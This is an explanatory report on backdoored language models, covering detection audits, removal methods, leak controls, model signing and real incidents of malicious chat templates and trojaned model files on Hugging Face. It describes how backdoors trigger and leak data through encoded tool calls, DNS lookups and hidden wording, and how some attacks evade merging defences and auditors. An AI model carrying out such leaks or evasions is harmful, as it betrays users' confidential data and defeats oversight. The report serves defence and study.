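Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model. Astra never declared any model clean, so it never wrongly cleared an edited one. Opus 5.5 reached a verdict on most models, but 47 of the 143 it called clean contained a backdoor. On these results, a flag from either auditor would justify a closer look, but a law firm deciding whether to install a model mainly needs reassurance that it is clean, and a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 would provide little.

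In an earlier exploratory audit, a session of Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model, but its instructions included an example that happened to name one of them. A second session inspected the clean version of the same model and mistook a normal activation pattern for tampering.

Microsoft's public announcement recommended AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, as Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. The research paper gives both rates but not the costs, which could be considerable. At up to two hours per model, auditing 100,000 models could take 200,000 hours of an AI agent's time.

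Kirkwood also argues that an auditor who catches experimental edits might not catch an attacker who designs edits to evade the audit. The paper's results don't rule this out, because all 114 edited models came from the same method, and its designers were not trying to hide the edits from the auditors.

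## Evidence on removing a backdoor or limiting what it can leak

Even the best auditors can't reliably certify that a model is clean, so a cautious owner may prefer to assume it has a backdoor. The owner can then alter the weights to try to remove the backdoor, or keep the weights and control what the model reads and what leaves the machine. IARPA's TrojAI programme began with detection, but according to Reese and colleagues it put more emphasis on removal in its later stages.

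### Fine-tuning, pruning and dilution

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is clean fine-tuning, in which the owner trains the model further on harmless examples. This may overwrite the backdoor by accident, as happened with the hidden encoding in *TrojanStego*. Fine-pruning is based on the idea that neurons used only by the backdoor are mostly inactive when the trigger is absent. The owner removes the neurons that stay nearly inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage.

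Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, compared both methods with their own, which they call knowledge dilution. The defender trains a separate copy of the original model on a small clean dataset and merges it with the suspect model. In the simplest kind of merge, each new weight is an average of the two old ones:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_suspect + λ θ_clean,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the merge halves any change that only the attacker made. Lethe's standard version follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the two versions had the same overall score on Llama 2.

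Lethe also looks up keywords from the user's request in WordNet, a dictionary database, and adds their definitions to the prompt to weaken the trigger's effect. In one test on a backdoored Llama 2 that sorted Twitter messages by emotion, adding definitions alone lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 98.2%. Merging alone lowered it to 12.9%, and using both lowered it to about 3%.

The table gives success rates for five other combinations of model and backdoor.

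| Model and payload | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Lethe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, wrong label, several trigger words needed | 100% | 100% | 33.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2, wrong label, backdoor edited into the weights | 100% | 0% | 54.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, harmful chat answers | 38% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion parameters), harmful chat answers | 75% | 55% | 85% | 16% |
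| Llama, an extra line in computer code | 43% | 42% | 35% | 0% |

Lethe is the most consistent of the three, though not the best in every row. Clean fine-tuning removed the edited backdoor but had no effect on the one that needed several trigger words. An owner who doesn't know which kind a model contains therefore can't tell whether fine-tuning has worked.

The defenses usually reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Fine-tuning often made the models more accurate on clean inputs, and Chen and colleagues reported losses below 3% for Lethe in almost all cases. But DeepSeek-R1's score on clean chat requests fell from 93% to 79% in one test of Lethe, and fine-pruning left Llama unable to solve any of the coding problems, although it had solved only 7.3% of them before. Lethe's training took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 for fine-tuning.

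The larger limitation is that the defender needs a trusted base model and some of the fine-tuning data. In the *Lethe* scenario, a user gives both to an outside company for fine-tuning and keeps a tenth of the data to train the clean copy. Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither. A defender who has both could use the clean copy alone, so merging makes sense only if the suspect model can do things that the clean copy can't. If the base model learned the backdoor in pre-training, both copies contain it, and merging them won't dilute it.

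Chen and colleagues also tested Lethe against an attacker who expects the merge and subtracts a clean model from the weights beforehand. This attack still succeeded 8.6% to 15.3% of the time across five models after Lethe was applied, compared with 1.2% to 3.6% for the ordinary attack on three of the same models.

### Turning down the neurons that a trigger uses

Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs don't activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* instead targets neurons that respond to a trigger. Its method, DeCNIP, searches for three-token strings that make the model react to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then measures each neuron's average activity with and without such a string, and shrinks the weights of the neurons whose activity differs most (multiplying them by 0.01 in one part of the paper, 0.1 in another).

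The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of backdoor, all of which made the model comply with harmful requests. DeCNIP lowered the backdoors' average success rate from 65.2% to 2.9%. Ordinary pruning lowered it to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on safety examples lowered it to 22.6%. After fine-tuning, the rate was only 1% to 3% in the Gemma and Qwen models but more than 50% in both Llama models. DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. It also lowered the success rate in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 56.5% to 7.3%.

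The search found mostly gibberish strings that did not resemble the planted triggers. However, the paper reports that both had similarly low success rates after the repair (2.9% and 2.5%). A defender may therefore not need the original trigger to disable a backdoor.

To use DeCNIP, a defender does need to know what the backdoor does. Its search looks for strings that make the model give harmful answers, so it would miss a backdoor that adds a web request to a harmless answer. The search also kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and no real defender would know how often that trigger works.

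### Why removing known backdoors doesn't certify an unknown one

A falling success rate can be misleading. One common removal method, gradient ascent, trains the model to stop giving the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this can redirect a backdoor in a text classifier instead of removing it. Let z_k be the model's score for label k, p_k the resulting probability, and y the attacker's label. The loss is −log p_y, and its gradients are

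p_y − 1 for the score z_y, and p_k for the score of every other label.

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the scores of all the others, but nothing in this procedure makes the model ignore the trigger. The model may give a triggered text a different wrong label, and the usual attack success rate will still drop because it counts only the attacker's label. Similarly, someone testing whether an agent still leaks data should check every outgoing call, not just requests to the address used in the removal training.

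Chapagain and colleagues instead train the classifier to give nearly the same probabilities for a text with and without the trigger. If the divergence between the two sets is at most ε, no label's probability can change by more than √(ε/2), or 10 percentage points when ε is 0.02. But the training covers only the triggers the defender supplies, and the researchers say it gives no guarantee that covers every possible trigger.

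Removing one backdoor can weaken others that the defender doesn't know about. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six models from three families, using eight backdoors that changed the text's language, sentiment or capitalisation, or forced a fixed sentence. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tried the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the switch to German also suppressed the switch to French, as did removing either capitalisation backdoor.

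The fixed sentences were much harder to remove this way. Unless the training targeted one of those two backdoors, the sentences kept appearing almost every time. A control model trained on about 84 million tokens of clean text without triggers kept all its backdoors. A defender who tested only the language backdoors might have concluded that the method works on every backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removes another when the two require similar changes to the model's activations. A defender can't check whether an unknown backdoor meets this condition, because the comparison requires its trigger.

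Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, try to weaken an unknown backdoor by removing a known one. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and the same purpose as the suspected one, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. In their main experiments, planting and removal each used 200 special examples. Different jailbreak triggers shifted the model's activations in similar directions in the middle and later layers, with cosine similarities of roughly 0.6 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. They report that removing the planted backdoor substantially reduced the success of the unknown jailbreak.

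This method, too, requires the defender to know the attacker's purpose. A firm worried about eavesdropping could plant a dummy backdoor that sends invented data to the firm's own server, then train it away. It is unknown whether this would also disable someone else's backdoor. The fixed-sentence result gives some reason for doubt, because leaking data to one fixed address also depends on reproducing a memorised string.

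None of the payloads in these removal experiments sends data anywhere. Even if the results carried over to backdoors that do, a low success rate could still let some requests leak. Suppose a leaking backdoor still worked on 2.9% of triggered requests, the average that DeCNIP achieved for jailbreaks. Over 100 triggered requests, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95% if each outcome were independent. Removal can therefore reduce how much an eavesdropper collects, but it doesn't justify giving the model unrestricted access to the internet.

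### Controlling what leaves

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* recommends using lists of approved addresses, inspecting tool calls, separating tools and checking where model weights come from. It leaves testing these defenses against its attack to future work.

A list of approved addresses blocks requests to the attacker's own server. The network or the tool software has to enforce the list, because the model can write any address. The model may still be able to leak data through an approved site, for instance by uploading it to a file-sharing site or code repository where a stranger can read it.

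Domain-name lookups are a less obvious gap. Before a computer connects to a named server, it looks up the server's numerical address through a directory service, which can pass the query on to whoever runs the domain. A model could leak a client's name by putting it in front of the attacker's domain, even if the firewall then blocked the connection. The firm therefore has to restrict lookups as well. In a laboratory test, Haryati and Zychlinski stole a credential from a container with most network access closed, which suggests that partial restrictions may not be enough, but the case for a strict list still rests mainly on argument.

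One defense is to separate tools so that no session can both read private data and contact the outside world. This would break Back-Reveal's sequence of tool calls. Separating only the memory tool from the web tool protects stored details but leaves the current request exposed. To protect current requests, a firm has to keep them out of any session with web access.

Secrets can then leak only through what passes between the two sessions. If the model that reads the client's file also writes the search query for the other session, it can put a secret in the query. A person can prevent this by writing the query without the model's help. The case for separating the sessions is also based on reasoning about how the attack works, not on measurements.

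Inspecting outgoing requests has more experimental support. The monitor in *SilentCall* did well against the paper's one upload command. At its measured false-alarm rate, an assistant that makes 500 calls a day would trigger about nine false alarms. An inspector can look for client names, long and apparently random strings, and text that matches the memory, even in common encodings such as the one Back-Reveal uses, but it is likely to miss a code that only the attacker knows.

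Limiting the length of each request doesn't solve this, because the company, price and date in the earlier example would fit into six characters of Base64, the family of encodings that Back-Reveal uses. The inspection must also happen before the software encrypts the request, because afterwards a network administrator can usually see which server the request goes to but not what it contains.

Paraphrasing blocks a different channel, messages hidden in the wording of a letter or published report. A person or a different model has to do the rewording, because the backdoored model could encode the secret again. Paraphrasing doesn't stop leaks through tool calls or messages that depend on meaning. For example, a model could signal one bit by mentioning delivery before price, and a faithful paraphrase might keep that order. Paraphrasing can also change the legal effect of a sentence, so a lawyer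 has to read the new version.

### Keeping secrets out of the context

Removing sensitive details from a request before it reaches the model stops the model from leaking them through any channel, because it never receives them. Software can replace a client's name with "Company A" and the lowest acceptable price with "Amount 1", then put the real values back into the finished letter. The model must not be able to read the table that links labels to real values, either from its memory or through its tools.

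Redaction protects only the details that the software recognises and removes. For example, a file about a merger between a small country's only two airlines identifies both clients even without their names. Some tasks also need a redacted value, such as deciding whether an offer is above the client's minimum, though ordinary software could make that comparison and pass the model only the result. The case for redaction is strong in principle, but none of the leak experiments described earlier measured how much a backdoor could still leak after redaction.

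Encryption in transit does not stop a backdoored model from leaking a user's request. It protects the request from interception on the way to the model, but the software then decrypts it so the model can read it. If the model writes a web request to the attacker, encryption in transit protects that web request from interception too.

Confidential computing also protects data while it is in use. A special area of the processor keeps the data encrypted in memory, so the company that runs the server can't read it. But the model runs inside that area and processes the request unencrypted, so a backdoored model can leak the request if the software there is allowed to contact other servers. The hardware can report which software it has loaded, which can confirm that the server is using a particular set of weights but not that those weights are harmless.

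### What a signature on the weights proves

Signing has the same limit. A publisher computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the weight file and signs it with a secret key. A customer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If even one weight has changed, the hash no longer matches. The check detects whether an intruder has replaced the stored weights or edited a few neurons, unless the intruder also has the signing key. It also detects altered weights that a fake mirror site presents as a well-known developer's.

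A valid signature doesn't show that the file was clean when the publisher signed it. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest developer can unknowingly sign one that learned a backdoor from poisoned web text. The customer must also know whose key it is, since an anonymous attacker can create a key too.

Provenance records can list the base model, the datasets, the training code and each later change, with a signature at every step. They help investigators trace a problem and identify the trusted original needed for comparing weights. But the records are only as reliable as the people and systems that produce them, and a developer can accurately record the use of a dataset without knowing that somebody poisoned it.

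Standards for signing AI models are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue that year. Signing is voluntary, and it helps only if customers check the signatures before loading the weights.

### The law firm's choices

Suppose the law firm wants to use a downloaded model to draft letters and research case law. A signed model from a developer it can identify is a better choice than an anonymous version adapted for legal work with a slightly higher benchmark score. The firm then checks the signature on its own machine and keeps the original file so that it can detect later changes.

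Next, the firm may fine-tune the model on its own letters to teach it the firm's style. This could destroy a fragile backdoor, but the firm shouldn't rely on that. Those letters should contain no client secrets, because some backdoors can retrieve training data.

The firm then runs two separate sessions. The drafting session can read client files but has no network access, and its chat window doesn't load images from web addresses. The research session can search but has no access to client files or the firm's memory tool. A lawyer who needs a precedent writes the question by hand, without the client's name or the price, and copies the useful results into the drafting session. This is slower and less convenient than letting one agent do everything.

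For the research session, the firm allows connections and lookups only to two legal databases. It records each query before encryption and blocks any that contains a client's name or an unexplained string of characters. Because this session contains no secrets, a bad query that gets past the check should do little harm.

When drafting letters, the firm can replace names and amounts with labels, which protects those details even if a letter contains a hidden message. If the remaining facts are sensitive and the recipient might be able to decode them from such a message, a lawyer rewrites the letter instead of correcting a few phrases. Rewriting most routine letters would be more work than the risk justifies.

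The database companies can still see what the lawyers search for, and may infer from a series of searches about airline mergers what a client is planning. The firm would face the same risk if its lawyers searched those databases without an AI model.

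## What has been found in released models and reported incidents

Published reports up to early December 2026 appear to contain no confirmed case of a model whose weights somebody deliberately backdoored to pass users' requests to an outsider. An obscure case may exist, because the reports are scattered over company blogs and security news. A confirmed leak from a released model would make it easier to justify the law firm's precautions, which take up its lawyers' time every day.

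Some released models contain deliberate backdoors. The Gaperon models have a harmless one, and Microsoft downloaded two other backdoored models from Hugging Face to test its trigger scanner, but none of these backdoors leaks data.

Microsoft made the most specific denial on 11 November 2026, about Lazarus, the method of editing a few neurons in a finished model. In Help Net Security's paraphrase, the company "has not observed threat actors weaponizing the technique", and ITPro reports the same. The denial doesn't cover backdoors that enter through fine-tuning or poisoned web text. It is also limited to what Microsoft has seen, and few people can see an edited neuron.

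### Malicious code in model files

Criminals use model repositories mostly to spread ordinary malware. Several companies scan model files for code that runs when the file is loaded. One of them, Protect AI, had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by 1 April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, according to its report *4M Models Scanned*.

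Protect AI flags any ability to run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent, so its figure of 51,700 is not a count of attacks. In an older count, Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of those 3,354 as unsafe.

Other companies report much smaller numbers. JFrog flagged around 100 models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

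The case with the most reported downloads was an imitation of a privacy tool. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal details from text and that a firm might use to redact client files. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes malicious code that the company found on 7 May in an imitation that had reached Hugging Face's list of trending models. Its instructions included running a script, which on Windows downloaded a program that took screenshots and stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the figure. Six more repositories used a similar script.

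Some attackers don't use a model. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led visitors to fake game cheats and from there to password-stealing malware, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

A tampered chat template is closer to a backdoor than any of this malware. A chat template is a small program, shipped with the model, that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the model reads, with markers separating the system prompt, the user's request and the replies. It runs before every answer. It can contain conditions, such as one that adds tool descriptions when tools are available, and an attacker can add a condition too.

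*Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, shows how well this works. A longer version by Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, writes the attack as a rule. If T is the original template, m the conversation and π the attacker's instruction, the altered template is

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

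This has the same form as Matsuoka's formula for a backdoored model, but the condition is in a text file and the weights are unchanged. The attacker needs no training data and only enough computing power to edit the file and upload it again. The new upload is unlikely to attract attention, because developers usually release full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed versions that people run at home. Most of those versions use GGUF, a format that stores the weights and template in a single file.

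The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, and average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when they had to encode it. They never included it without the trigger.

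A further demonstration leaked private data, which an address alone does not do. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent an altered template and had it buy two items from a mock shop. When the payment form appeared, the agent sent the customer's name, email, postal address, card number, expiry date and security code to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase as usual. It did this in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. With so few trials, the true success rate when triggered could be as low as about 40%. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with a Mistral model, 69% with gpt-oss-20b and 19% with a Qwen model. The Qwen model often ran out of room while reasoning or attended only to the user's task.

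A Lazarus edit produces a fixed output, but a template gives the model a plain-language instruction that it can apply to whatever the user has just typed, which is a big advantage for an eavesdropper. *BadTemplate* (2026), a second paper on the idea, also describes inserting a hidden instruction into the system prompt without any training.

The disadvantage for an attacker is that anybody can read a template. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 260 hours. A customer can also compare a template with the developer's original, although a difference doesn't prove an attack, because many organisations change their templates for good reasons. An attacker can also disguise the condition that triggers the backdoor. Inspecting templates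 is still far easier than searching billions of weights, but it wasn't happening. The researchers' altered models passed every automatic scan on Hugging Face, and neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models, had committed to a fix by the time of publication.

### The five models of November 2026

Attackers were using the technique before the end of the year. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

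Two of them had a Windows trojan at the end of the file, after the weights, in a part that the software running the model does not read. On 26 November the uploader changed the template so that every reply began with a command to unpack and start the trojan. The other three targeted coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that their templates contained instructions for an agent with terminal access to download and run a script whenever the user typed a very common opening to a question. The contents of the script are unknown.

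Those three models are the closest real case to this attack. The trigger occurs in ordinary requests, and the payload is a tool call that could have fetched software to copy those requests. But the instruction was in the template, not the weights, and there is no public evidence that any request left a user's machine.

The "2400+ victims" in the title are downloads. Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,946 were of the two models that contained the trojan, and copies downloaded before 26 November lacked the template that would start it. Even with the new template, users are infected only if they run the command the model prints, according to the Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The number of people harmed is therefore unknown and probably much smaller than 2,400. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen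 auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, another distributor, whose page showed 173 downloads.

The web page *Canary* claims that there are 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models. That count may cover something different, such as harmless demonstrations. The page is anonymous and undated, so its claim is only a lead for further investigation.

| Scan | Coverage | Result |
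| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI, older count | over 400,000 models | 3,354 able to run arbitrary code |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious features |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | 5 malicious models |
| *Canary*, undated | 185,000 models | 24 malicious templates |

These scans look for code, altered templates and, in Protect AI's case, tampering with the computation graph. A model fine-tuned to leak requests would pass all of them.

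### Politically sensitive words and less secure code

Finding a learned backdoor in a released model requires testing how the model behaves. The best-known attempt is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published on 20 November 2025. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, on its own machines, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results.

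CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were unrelated to the task, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or a company run by Uyghurs. It sent each combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second language model rated the security of the code, and its ratings matched a human reviewer's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

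In CrowdStrike's test, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt did not describe the customer. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so DeepSeek-R1's baseline was not unusual. DeepSeek-R1's share rose to 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

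CrowdStrike collected only 250 answers for each description. If the baseline also rests on 250, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so a few of the 121 descriptions would probably show one even if the wording made no difference. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number it tested. Still, chance doesn't explain well why mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong in particular led to worse code, and a follow-up test also suggests that the subject matters. When asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, the model repeatedly produced one with severe security flaws. Its website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

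The pattern resembles a backdoor, with a topic as the trigger and insecure code as the payload. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. That association could then affect unrelated work, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Reese and colleagues' natural trojans are similar in that nobody planted the trigger.

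The refusals are better evidence that the model was trained on the topic itself. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so this behaviour must be in them. The likely explanation is still political censorship, which a developer would have no reason to connect with code security.

Showing intent would require a different kind of evidence, such as the training data, internal documents or a payload that serves an identifiable party. Anyone who finds the flaw can exploit insecure code in a Tibetan control system, so the flaw doesn't point to a particular beneficiary. A backdoor that sent users' requests to one server would be easier to interpret, because someone must own that server. CrowdStrike didn't test for leaks, so its results are not evidence that any occurred.

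### Cheaper ways to read other people's requests

Outsiders have been able to read requests to hosted assistants without tampering with the model. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. In summer 2025, ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link appeared in Google's search results, and OpenAI removed the option that let search engines list them. Hundreds of thousands of shared conversations with xAI's Grok also became searchable.

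An attacker who finds an open database gets the requests of many users at once, including old ones. The attacker doesn't have to train a backdoor, choose a trigger or guess which tools the victim will connect. But the attacker can't choose the victim, and none of these leaks would have exposed a firm that runs its own model.

For such a firm, malware is the easier alternative. The trojan in the November files records keystrokes, reads the clipboard and takes screenshots. It would capture a lawyer's question to any assistant, local or hosted, along with the passwords saved in the browser. The attacker had persuaded people to download a model and used the download to deliver a conventional trojan, which is a sensible choice for anyone who wants wallets and passwords as well as conversations.

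A backdoor in the weights is useful to an attacker mainly against an organisation that scans its files for malware, reads its templates and keeps its databases closed, but still lets an agent with access to confidential material contact outside servers.

### Whether the warnings run ahead of the evidence

Microsoft wants companies to check model weights as strictly as they check code, according to TechRadar. ITPro reports that the company wants models compared with their original weights, every upload scanned for anomalies, and a clear statement that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour. NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component, and IARPA funded work on backdoor detection for years. This shows that official bodies also take the problem seriously, but neither example is a report of an attack.

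Planting a backdoor has become cheap, which is an argument for acting early. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI model for under $100* reports that the cybersecurity lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Another argument for acting early is that criminals were using chat template attacks by November 2026, after the first papers on them appeared that February.

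Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He accepts that the research "warrants preparation" but finds the term "sleeper agent" too cinematic for a supply chain attack. His colleague Gabrielle Hempel is more worried. She argues that people have learned from decades of security work not to trust software just because it behaves well in tests, and that the danger grows as companies let models act on their behalf.

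The evidence so far favors Kirkwood's position. Every confirmed attack described here used ordinary code or a template, so a firm with a limited budget should check those first. But Microsoft's other recommendations, such as restricting outgoing traffic and requiring a person to approve risky tool calls, would also have helped against the November models, so a firm can justify them without believing that anyone has yet backdoored a model's weights.

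### How much the lack of cases proves

A lack of reported cases is only as informative as the chance that somebody would have noticed one. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that a leaking backdoor exists in some released model, and d the probability that somebody would have found it and said so. If nobody has reported one, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Someone who starts at 50% should drop to about 9% if d is 0.9, but only to about 47% if d is 0.1.

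The value of d depends on the kind of backdoor. If a popular model sent search requests from thousands of installations to one server, an administrator would eventually see the unfamiliar address in the logs, and security companies compete to publish such finds. For this kind of attack d is probably high, so the lack of reported cases is decent evidence that no widely used model is doing it.

The tools for finding subtler backdoors are weak, and a firm that noticed a strange upload might well blame ordinary malware, wipe the machine and never examine the model. If a backdoor is triggered only by one company's name and sends a few short messages a year, the chance that it would be detected and reported, d, is close to zero, and the lack of reports should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether such backdoors exist.
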